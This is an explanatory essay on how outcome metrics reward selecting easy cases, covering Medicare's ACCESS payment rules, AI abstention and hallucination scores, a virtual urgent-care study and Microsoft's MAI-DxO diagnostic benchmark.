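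The model also assumes that providers know how much each patient would benefit, are indifferent to risk, and bear no costs except those built into the limits on whom they can treat. It also requires the agency to estimate untreated outcomes accurately. If the agency wrongly believed that 65% of severe patients would recover without treatment, each one treated would lower the provider's score, and a provider trying to maximize its score would refuse them all. Wang and colleagues point out that the estimate can come from trials or records of untreated patients elsewhere, even if those data don't cover the provider's own treatment.

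### Ranking providers by total benefit

Total benefit works as a reward but not for ranking hospitals, because it grows with the number of patients. Suppose hospital A has the 300 patients in the example, and hospital B has 400 mild, 100 moderate and 100 severe patients. Both treat everyone and get the same results in each group. B ranks higher on total benefit, with 94 extra successes to A's 91. Dividing by the number of patients gives 30.3 extra successes per 100 for A and 15.7 for B, which makes B look about half as good.

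Wang and colleagues solve this by weighting each patient's benefit by

g(x) = (1 / n) × (share of patients like x in a reference population / their share at this hospital)

where n is the number of people the hospital could have treated. With a reference population divided equally among the three groups, both hospitals score 30.3 per 100. This is direct standardization applied to benefit instead of success, so it too needs every hospital to have some patients of every kind. The proof also assumes that hospitals have room for everyone they want to treat. A good hospital with too few beds would still rank too low.

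Dividing by n does not bring back the incentive to refuse patients, because n counts everyone on the list of candidates, including those the hospital turned away. This holds only if the hospital cannot influence who is on that list.

### When the provider knows more

Even if the agency correctly estimates how patients would do without treatment, it can reward the wrong choices when the provider knows something about the patients that the agency does not. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the agency's data, and 40% of them would recover without treatment. The provider can tell that they belong to two groups of 100.

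| | Success rate with treatment | Success rate without treatment | True effect of treating all 100 | Credit from the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 65% | 70% | −5 | +25 |
| Frail patients | 35% | 10% | +25 | −5 |

The agency subtracts 40% for every patient, so a provider that follows the metric treats the robust patients, whom treatment harms, and refuses the frail ones, whom it would help. The agency credits the provider with 25 extra successes, but treatment actually led to five fewer.

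Wang and colleagues prove that regret per patient is at most 2γ, where γ is the average distance between the agency's estimate of a patient's untreated outcome and the more accurate figure the provider knows. Because the agency lacks the provider's knowledge, the metric can overstate or understate the value of any treatment plan by up to γ. A worse plan can therefore score higher than a better one only if their true values differ by at most 2γ. In the example, γ is 0.30, so the limit for 200 patients is 120 lost successes, compared with an actual shortfall of 30.

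Wang and colleagues also tested the metrics on data from 7,264 patients in a stroke trial. They fitted a statistical model to predict each patient's outcome with and without heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and treated the predictions as the true outcomes. When the agency had all the information the provider had, rewarding total benefit raised the average outcome score by 0.025. When it knew nothing about individual patients, the same reward lowered the score by 0.049, which is worse than treating nobody. Giving the agency patients' age and sex increased the loss to 0.064.

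The tests show that adjusting for a few convenient facts can be worse than adjusting for none, but this isn't always the case. The same test on 300 horses with colic found no difference between knowing the animal's age and knowing nothing. The tests also don't show how real doctors would behave, because the provider in them was simulated.

### How ACCESS pays for results

Medicare began ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a large experiment in paying by results, on 5 July 2026, and it is due to last ten years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses it to pay for care that relies heavily on technology. In some cases software treats patients directly while a clinician supervises. One example in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* is a programme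 for joint and muscle problems that combines AI-guided exercise with wearable monitors, supervised by a physical therapist.

By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations into ACCESS, most of which had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care. The programme will expand in 2027 to conditions including chronic lung disease and substance use disorder (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

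People in traditional Medicare join voluntarily, with or without a referral. The organisation checks their eligibility and obtains their consent, and it has 60 days to send CMS baseline measurements. It then receives a fixed amount for a year of care. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the rates through December 2027.

| Conditions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
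| High blood pressure, or at least two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic joint and muscle pain | $180 | No further payment |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient owes the rest, which the organisation may waive. CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly instalments and holds back the other half until it has seen the results.

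Most targets depend on where the patient started. A patient meets the blood pressure target by lowering the systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) by 15 mmHg or by finishing below 130. A patient who starts at 160 needs to reach 145. CMS says measuring patients against their own starting point reduces the incentive to avoid patients whose conditions are poorly controlled.

A patient counts as a success only if they meet every required target. The attainment rate is the number of successes divided by the number of enrolled patients whose year has ended. An organisation with a rate of at least 50% receives full payment. Below that, its share of full payment is its rate divided by 50%, so a rate of 40% earns 80% of full payment. The outcome adjustment never cuts payment by more than half.

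Under the substitute-spend adjustment, CMS also cuts payment if too many patients start similar care elsewhere for the same condition, such as physical therapy for back pain. An organisation receives full payment only if at least 90% of its patients avoid such services. If only 80% do, it receives 80/90, or 89%, of full payment. The largest possible cut is 25%. CMS applies only the larger of this cut and the cut for poor results, so an organisation that loses 20% for poor results loses nothing more unless fewer than 72% of its patients avoid substitute services.

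### What the payment formula encourages

Although CMS judges organisations by an average, the payment formula behaves more like a total. Let N be the number of patients, S the number of successes and P Medicare's full payment per patient. When the attainment rate is between 25% and 50%, and ignoring substitute services,

payment = N × P × (S / N) / 0.5 = 2 × P × S

The number of patients cancels out of the formula. In the first row of the rate table P is $288, so each success is worth $576. A new patient with a 20% chance of success adds $115 on average, and one with a 90% chance adds $518. A hard case can lower a published average, but under this formula it never reduces income. However, if a year of care costs $200 per patient, an organisation loses money on the hard case and profits from the easy one.

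As long as an organisation's success rate stays at or above 50%, each additional patient brings in the full $288, however poor their chances. An organisation with 60 successes among 100 patients could add 20 patients with no chance of success and still receive full payment for all 120. This protects difficult patients, but the protection will shrink as the threshold rises. CMS says the threshold will rise with each year of participation, though the current rules keep it at 50% for everyone through 2027.

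However, the formula is based on total successes rather than the extra successes an organisation produces. An organisation that enrolled only the mild patients from the earlier example would have an attainment rate of 98%, while one that enrolled only the severe patients would have a rate of 60%. Both would receive full payment for 100 patients, even though the first would have produced one extra success and the second 50.

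### Where selection could enter

The ACCESS rules make selection possible, but nobody has observed it because there are no final results yet. Organisations can report success early, but not before January 2027 for pain and mental health or April 2027 for the other conditions.

The most obvious incentive to select patients is that a patient with more conditions has to meet more targets for the same payment. Everyone in the high blood pressure group has blood pressure and weight targets, and those with prediabetes or abnormal cholesterol have another target for each. If a patient has an 80% chance of meeting each target and the chances are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 64% with two targets and 41% with four. Someone with a body mass index under 30 meets the weight target by not gaining more than 5%. The most profitable patient may therefore be someone under that threshold whose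 only problem is high blood pressure. *Assessing ACCESS*, by the health policy consultancy McDermott+, notes that the flat payments do not adjust for how ill patients are.

Organisations may advertise directly to the public, so they can look for such patients. According to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), CMS was also sending Medicare patients letters about the programme in November, which should make the mix of applicants depend less on companies' advertising.

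CMS itself excludes some people, including those with severe heart failure or moderate to severe dementia, because the programme would not suit them. Organisations may propose further exclusions on safety grounds, but they need CMS's approval and cannot leave out a whole condition.

The rules are stricter after enrolment. An organisation may remove a patient only in limited circumstances, such as a move outside its area. Patients who quit or stop responding remain in the denominator and count as failures unless they have met their targets, which removes the usual reward for losing track of unsuccessful cases. But if the organisation sends no baseline within the first 60 days, CMS ends the enrolment. An organisation that discovered in those weeks that a patient was difficult could therefore let the deadline pass, though it would lose the patient's payments.

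The substitute-spend adjustment could discourage organisations from taking people who see many specialists, because they may be more likely to start treatment elsewhere. CMS limits this by counting only new care on a short list of services. Patients can still see any Medicare provider.

### Blood pressure that falls without treatment

Baseline-based targets protect patients who start far from good control, but they also reward improvement that would have happened anyway. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so an unusually high reading is probably above the person's usual level. The next reading is likely to be lower even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean.

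Suppose that the population average is 140 mmHg and that 36% of the variance in readings comes from changes within the same person. The other 64% comes from lasting differences between people. With bell-shaped variation, the expected later reading is

140 + 0.64 × (first reading − 140)

For a first reading of 160, this gives an average second reading of 140 + 0.64 × 20 = 152.8. The average fall of 7.2 mmHg, none of it due to treatment, is almost half of the 15 mmHg that CMS requires.

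Payment depends on individual patients' results, and some patients' blood pressure will fall by much more than the average. The next table assumes that readings in the population have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg.

| First reading | Reading needed for success | Expected later reading without treatment | Share who succeed without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Below 130 | 134.9 | 38% |
| 140 | Below 130 | 140.0 | 26% |
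| 150 | 135 or lower | 146.4 | 23% |
| 160 | 145 or lower | 152.8 | 31% |
| 180 | 165 or lower | 165.6 | 48% |

On these assumptions, patients are most likely to meet the target if their first reading is just above the 130 limit or extremely high, and least likely if it is in between. An organisation that recruited people straight after an alarming reading would look successful even if its software did nothing. If its care actually lowered everyone's pressure by 8 mmHg, about half of those who started at 160 would meet the target, but 31 of every 50 who met it would have done so without the care.

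Early reporting could add to this. For blood pressure, an organisation may submit its final result at any time from 90 days before the end of the year, and CMS does not cancel a success if later readings are worse. If an organisation took readings on three separate occasions and submitted the lowest, the share of untreated patients with a first reading of 160 who succeed would rise from 31% to about 57%. That would be enough for full payment if those patients had no other difficult targets.

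CMS has rules that limit these effects. Each submission must average at least three readings from an approved cuff that transmits them automatically, and CMS can demand the device's logs. Averaging three readings from one sitting removes momentary variation but not differences between weeks, so averaging across days helps more. If the baseline in the example averaged readings from two independent days, the expected fall from 160 would be 4.4 mmHg instead of 7.2. CMS also removes people who enrolled only because they reported high blood pressure if later readings show they don't have it, they take no medicine for it, and they have no other qualifying condition.

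### Published results and the control group

CMS plans to publish each organisation's risk-adjusted results in a public directory, along with the method. This could bring back the incentive to refuse hard cases, which the payment formula weakens. An organisation with a 60% attainment rate can accept a patient who is unlikely to succeed and still receive full payment, but its published rate will fall unless the risk model accounts for that patient's poor chances. A model that adjusts for high first readings only as a marker of severe illness could make the distortion worse, since some patients with high readings are especially likely to improve without help.

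The control group is the best protection against mistaking natural improvement for good care. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten people who try to enrol to this group, whose members keep their normal Medicare benefits but go without ACCESS for 12 months. Their results can show what would have happened without the programme, which Wang and colleagues' metric requires.

CMS uses this comparison to evaluate ACCESS as a whole, not to pay individual organisations. It plans to rely on Medicare claims, surveys and other data, so it may not have matching blood pressure readings for the control group. Selective recruitment would affect both groups equally, so the comparison would still be fair but would apply only to the kind of people organisations recruited. Selection after random assignment is a bigger problem, because organisations confirm a patient's diagnosis and send the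 baseline after CMS has made the assignment, and people who drop out at those steps disappear only from the treated group. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluators will have to count everyone who was offered a place, including those who never started.

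## AI systems that answer only some cases

An evaluation of ACCESS can miss people who drop out before treatment starts. An AI system's record can similarly omit cases, because many systems pass their lowest-confidence cases to a person. Engineers call this abstention, or selective prediction. A system's coverage is the share of arriving cases that it handles itself.

Abstaining is often sensible, since referring a doubtful case to a doctor may be safer than guessing. But it also lets the developer decide which cases the outcome metric counts.

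### Confidence, coverage and accuracy

A system that abstains usually gives each case a confidence score, and its developer sets a threshold. The system answers cases that score at or above the threshold and passes on the rest. Two figures then describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

accuracy on answered cases = right answers / cases answered

Multiplying the two gives right answers as a share of all cases.

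Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases, divided by its confidence into five groups of 200. From the most confident group to the least, it would get 98%, 94%, 86%, 70% and 40% of cases right. The table shows what happens as the developer lowers the confidence threshold to add one group at a time.

| Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Right answers as a share of all cases | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong, per 100 cases |
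|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.0% | 19.6% | 4 | 19.2 |
| 40% | 96.0% | 38.4% | 16 | 36.8 |
| 60% | 92.7% | 55.6% | 44 | 51.2 |
| 80% | 87.0% | 69.6% | 104 | 59.2 |
| 100% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 224 | 55.2 |

Plotting the first two columns against each other gives the coverage-accuracy curve. The curve slopes only because the confidence scores help predict which answers are correct. If the scores were random, abstaining would not raise accuracy, which would stay at about 77.6% at every level of coverage.

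A developer can make the same system look better or worse than people by reporting its accuracy at only one level of coverage. Suppose people handle all 1,000 cases and get 85% right. The system is ahead if it answers 80% of cases, getting 87.0% of those right, but behind if it answers all of them. Even the lead at 80% coverage may disappear when both are compared on the same cases, because people might get 92% right on those 800 cases and 57% on the other 200.

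A fixed threshold can also hide a change in the cases. If twice as many cases from the two least certain groups arrived next month, a system that answers only the top three groups would still score 92.7%. Its coverage would fall from 60% to 43%, but nobody would notice unless the developer also published coverage.

### When guessing pays

An AI system can raise its accuracy on answered cases by declining hard ones, just as a surgeon can improve their average results by refusing high-risk patients. A developer who cared only about this accuracy figure would have the system answer only 20% of cases, or fewer.

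If accuracy is instead measured over all cases, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank one, so a system raises its expected score by guessing even when it has a 40% chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers gives a result between these extremes. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores zero, then answering a case with probability p of being right earns on average

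p − c × (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above c / (1 + c). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of one point, it pays above 50%, which is why the last column of the table peaks at 80% coverage. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. The right threshold therefore depends on the cost of a mistake.

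### How often language models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer and penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test. Artificial Analysis says the current version has 3,000 questions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the three main figures that the firm publishes. Accuracy is right answers as a share of all questions. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. If a model got 65% of all questions right and had a hallucination rate of 59%, about 21% of its responses would be wrong, not 59%.

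In the firm's autumn 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, with a net score of 46. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these if partial answers count as abstentions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 5% | 22% |
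| Coverage | 63% | 90% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 93% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is nine points ahead on accuracy when all questions count, but 17 points behind when only answered questions count. Someone who can easily check an answer may prefer the model that is right more often, while anyone who will act on it unchecked should probably prefer the one that is rarely wrong.

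OpenAI's newer models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. Astra still ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

A model can guess less and still give more right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. A higher confidence threshold for answering could not have done this alone, because it can only reduce the number of right answers, so the newer model must also have been able to answer more questions correctly. The firm changed the test's questions in October, so the later figure of 59% does not show that guessing has increased.

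The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If the next version correctly answers ten of the questions that the old one declined, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

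Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% in its overall index of model ability. A model that declined every question would get full marks for avoiding hallucination and none for accuracy.

### A clinic where the AI withheld some advice

Abstention affected one of the best-known comparisons of AI with doctors at work. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary visits by real patients to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in California, rather than the published cases used in diagnostic contests.

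Patients at the clinic first answer about 25 questions in a chat. An AI system built by the company K Health combines the answers with the patient's medical records, then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. Every patient then has a video visit with a clinician, who can scroll down to see the suggestions.

When the system calculates an intermediate probability that the patient needs an emergency department, it suggests only that the doctor consider sending the patient there and withholds its other advice. Zeltzer and colleagues explain that this leaves doctors to judge for themselves when the urgency is unclear and the AI's predictions may be less useful.

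The study initially included every visit by an adult with an acute complaint between 12 June and 14 July 2024, but fewer than half of those visits remained in the final sample.

| Reason for leaving visits out | Visits removed | Visits left |
|---|---|---|
| None (all acute visits) | – | 1,023 |
| Symptoms outside the five chosen groups | 290 | 733 |
| Incomplete records | 94 | 639 |
| AI withheld its advice | 133 | 506 |
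| Clinician was not a physician | 45 | 461 |

The five groups were respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms. Zeltzer and colleagues chose them in advance because the AI had been highly accurate on them in earlier research. Technical faults caused most of the incomplete records, so those records probably matter less. Among visits with the chosen symptoms and complete records, the AI covered 506 of 639, or 79%.

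Four experienced physicians rated the AI's advice and the treating physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They reviewed all 199 visits in which the AI and the treating physician differed, and a random 85 of the 262 in which the two agreed. The researchers then weighted the ratings to represent all 461 visits.

| | AI advice | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
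| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The AI more often followed guidelines and recommended tests that physicians had left out, such as a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. Physicians coped better with patients whose stories changed during the visit, and were better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department.

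Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but supplied roughly two-thirds of the AI's overall lead over physicians. Reviewers preferred the AI's advice in 40.8% of these visits and the physician's decision in 9.2%. Without them, the AI's lead (the share of visits in which it did better minus the share in which the physician did) would fall from 9.5 percentage points to about 4. A clinic with few urinary patients should therefore expect a smaller advantage.

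### Who rated the advice, and against what

The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI because its format was so different from the physicians'. They often disagreed with each other, and 114 of the 199 visits in which the AI and physician differed needed a third reviewer. The AI did better in about 96 visits and worse in 52, so its lead would disappear if bias had flipped the verdict in its favor in 22 visits.

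K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data, analyse it and conduct the ratings. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic in a joint venture with K Health. Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University and Joshua Pevnick of Cedars-Sinai designed the study, and the researchers from outside the company controlled the interpretation.

The physicians compared with the AI could see its advice before deciding, but nobody recorded whether they looked. If they followed good advice from the AI, their own ratings would have risen and the gap would have narrowed. They also learned things during the video visit that the AI had not been told in the chat. For both reasons, the study may understate the AI's ability on the cases it answered. The study also did not follow patients afterwards, so it cannot show whether better-rated advice led to better health.

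Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) gave the result, the number of visits, the joint venture and the funding, but did not mention the withheld cases or the unblinded ratings. It quoted K Health's co-founder Ran Shaul, who said the test took place "in real-world conditions, not contrived scenarios". The conditions were real, but a reader could easily have assumed that the 461 visits included everyone who came to the clinic with those symptoms.

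### What the withheld cases could change

The AI received optimal ratings in about 355 of the 461 visits in which it gave advice, or 77.1%. If it gets no credit for the 133 visits in which it withheld advice, its rate falls to 355 out of 594, or 59.8%.

Nobody rated the physicians' decisions in the 133 withheld visits, so their rate of optimal decisions over all 594 visits can only be bounded. About 310 of their decisions in the other visits were rated optimal. Their overall rate would be 52.1% if none of their decisions in the withheld visits were optimal, and 74.5% if all of them were. The AI's 59.8% lies inside that range, so it is unknown whether the AI or the physicians did better overall.

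Physicians would overtake the AI if they made optimal decisions in 46 of the 133 withheld visits, or about 35%. They made optimal decisions in 67.1% of the visits that the study rated, so by this count they would come out ahead unless the withheld visits were far harder.

This is an illustration, not a corrected result. The total of 594 is approximate because some of the withheld visits may have been with clinicians who were not physicians. Counting every abstention as a failure is also harsh, because the suggestion to consider the emergency department may have been right for some patients, and withholding the rest of the advice may be good practice. If the AI had given full advice in all 133 visits, its rate could have been between 59.8% and 82.2%.

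A clinic deciding whether to use the AI could follow its advice where it gives any and leave the other patients to physicians. On the study's ratings, about 46 more of the 594 visits would then get an optimal decision than if physicians decided every case, a gain of 7.7 percentage points. The 133 visits where the AI withheld advice don't affect this gain, because physicians decide those either way. But this holds only if physicians decide as well after an AI has abstained as they would without one.

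### How clinicians respond when an AI abstains

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each disease had its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

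Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six included at least one prediction that the researchers had identified as probably wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. One group of 125 saw all the predictions. For the other 134, the system hid the doubtful ones and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was probably wrong.

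| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed the excess of unneeded treatments but resulted in as many missed treatments as wrong advice did. Overall accuracy was not significantly lower with abstention than without AI, but missed treatments rose significantly. For these patients, missing a needed treatment may well be more dangerous than giving an unneeded one.

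Clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Clinicians who had never used such tools in practice missed treatments 13 percentage points more often when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI, compared with two points more often among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

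The experiment's design made abstention look better than it would in practice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the system hid nearly all the wrong predictions and few correct ones. A real system has only its confidence scores, so it would show more wrong predictions and hide more correct ones. On the other hand, the clinicians were answering an online survey, and may take more care with patients. They also always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for part of the decline from 62%. Only the comparison between the two groups that used AI was randomized.

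These results make the 7.7-point gain at Cedars-Sinai less certain, but probably do not remove it. If abstention lowered the share of optimal decisions in the 133 withheld visits by seven points, the same amount by which it lowered accuracy in the experiment, about nine fewer decisions would be optimal and the gain would shrink to about 6 points. Abstention could instead improve decisions at the clinic, because the system suggests considering the emergency department when it abstains, which may make physicians more cautious.

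### Resolution and containment in customer service

Companies that use chatbots for customer service divide cases between software and staff on a much larger scale. One common headline figure is the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching staff. Another is the resolution rate, which is supposed to be the share in which the chatbot solved the customer's problem, but someone has to decide what counts as solved.

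Under one rule, a conversation counts as resolved only if the customer confirms that the answer helped. A looser rule also counts customers who leave without asking for more help, some of whom have given up. A vendor may wait a few days to see whether the customer returns, or have another AI model read the conversation and judge whether it was resolved. The denominator of the resolution rate also varies, since a vendor can leave out customers who asked for a person before the chatbot had tried to help.

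Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company. Of these, 150 ask for a person at once and 250 reach one later. The other 600 deal only with the company's chatbot. It solves the problem for 360 customers, although only 120 of them say so. Of the 240 whose problems remain, 90 come back within a week and 150 give up.

| What counts as success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer to staff, leaving out customers who asked for a person at once | 600 / 850 | 71% |
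| No transfer to staff (containment) | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| No transfer and no return within a week | 510 / 1,000 | 51% |
| Problem solved | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Customer confirmed the solution | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |

All five rates describe the same chatbot on the same day. A company could raise the first three by hiding the button that connects customers to staff, as long as those customers gave up instead of coming back. A vendor that charges for each resolution also earns more when "resolution" is defined loosely.

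### Whether staff are left with harder cases

A chatbot that takes mostly simple requests leaves staff with a harder mix of cases. For example, staff might at first handle all 1,000 conversations. They solve 95% of the 700 simple ones, taking five minutes each, and 70% of the 300 hard ones, taking 15 minutes each. A chatbot then takes 500 of the simple ones and solves 90% of them.

| | Staff before | Staff after | Chatbot |
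|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Problems solved | 875 (87.5%) | 400 (80%) | 450 (90%) |
| Average staff time | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | – |

The chatbot appears to do better than the staff, although the staff solve more of the simple problems. The company now solves 850 problems instead of 875 but uses 31% less staff time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an unsolved problem, which neither success rate measures.

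A rise in average staff time would not prove that this had happened. Staff may also need longer because the chatbot annoyed the customer, or because it passed on the conversation without a summary and staff have to start again.

Staff ratings of difficulty are not conclusive either. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians rated case difficulty from 1 to 4. Cases with a doubtful prediction averaged 1.17 without AI and 1.27 when the AI abstained, although they came from the same set of patients. The difference is small, and the researchers did not test it for significance, but it suggests that a case can feel harder because an AI system has abstained.

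A better check is to sort conversations by the customer's first message and compare the mix that reached staff before and after the chatbot was introduced. If the staff's success rate and average time for each type of request have not changed, the change in mix explains their worse overall figures. If they have become slower at the same type of request, the way the chatbot hands over conversations may be the cause.

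## AI against doctors on chosen cases

Customer service chatbots usually get the easier share of the work, but in the best-known tests of AI against doctors, researchers choose the cases and give both sides the same kind. Neither side can gain from an easier caseload. The choice of cases, the scoring rule and the comparator (the people an AI system is compared with and the conditions they work under) still affect how large the gap looks.

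### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025 Microsoft announced MAI-DxO. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, from a series whose cases the journal selects for difficulty and teaching value. The doctor or AI being tested first sees two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request, and makes up a plausible result if the published case does not include a requested test. A second model grades the final diagnosis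 from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis.

The human participants were 21 doctors from the US and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, worked alone, and could not use search engines, language models or other outside help. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best doctor reached 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored between 79.9% and 85.5% in its main versions.

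*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. The system now ran on GPT-5, and Microsoft had made the comparison fairer by reporting results for doctors who could use textbooks and online references and by adding a set of more typical emergency department cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The exact 2026 figures below come from a Russian news report, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026).

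| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Lead in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, teaching cases, doctors without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 | 4.3 |
| 2026, teaching cases, doctors without references | 83.2% | 22.3% | 60.9 | 3.7 |
| 2026, teaching cases, doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 | 1.7 |

In the 2026 paper, the lead fell from 61 points to 34, almost entirely because the doctors did better; the system's score fell by only three points. The emergency cases are easier than the teaching cases, but they also come from hospital records rather than journal articles, so the last row does not isolate the effect of easier cases.

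News outlets could choose among these ratios, and two of them reported different figures that are both correct. The South Korean site inews24 (2026) reported that the system was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, while Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that it was more than twice as accurate.

### What hard cases do to the gap

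An AI system can have a larger lead over doctors on hard cases because doctors get more of them wrong. If doctors diagnose 90% of ordinary patients correctly, no system can beat them by more than ten percentage points, and a system can be four times as accurate as doctors only if they are right at most a quarter of the time. The choice of teaching cases therefore probably makes MAI-DxO's lead larger than it would be in everyday practice, but it doesn't explain the whole lead, which was still large on the emergency cases.

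The choice of doctors also gives the AI an advantage. A generalist would normally refer these patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues agree that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases. They ask whether an AI system should be compared with individual doctors or with a whole hospital team. The 2026 paper still included no specialists or teams.

Comparing the system with the hospitals that treated these patients would instead be unfair to the system. A journal can use a case for teaching only if the answer is known, so the set excludes cases the doctors never solved. This selection alone would put the hospitals' success rate close to 100%.

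The right comparison depends on who would otherwise see the patient. For a remote clinic with no specialist nearby, the researchers suggest a lone generalist. But that generalist has the internet, so the relevant figure is closer to 36% than to 20%. The researchers reasonably banned searching in 2025 because doctors might have found the published cases online, and for the same reason the 36% could slightly overstate the doctors' ability. But the 2025 instructions asked doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, so haste may have lowered their scores.

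Some other suspicions about the comparison are weak. The AI systems were tested on all 304 cases and the doctors on only 56, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized the answers to those cases. When doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the automatic judge on five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

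A more serious problem is that none of the teaching cases involved a healthy patient. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and ten have a dangerous disease. A system that detects nine of the ten would score 90% on a test made up only of dangerous cases. If it also flags a tenth of the other 990 people, it raises 99 false alarms, and 92% of its warnings in the clinic are wrong. The emergency cases only partly fix this, because those patients had been admitted to hospital, so people sent home with minor problems are still missing.

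Cost depends on the settings too. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO ordered tests worth an estimated $5,431 per teaching case, compared with $4,725 for the doctors. Under the tightest limit that Antipov reports, that figure fell to $1,303, and the system still got 79.6% of cases right.

Most of these objections would still apply to a stronger model. GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the panel of imaginary doctors, so the language model accounts for most of the lead, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. MAI-DxO's 17% error rate on the teaching cases therefore does not show what AI can do now. But the same test would still include no healthy patients and compare a better model with no specialists, and the model's score would not show whether anyone received better treatment.

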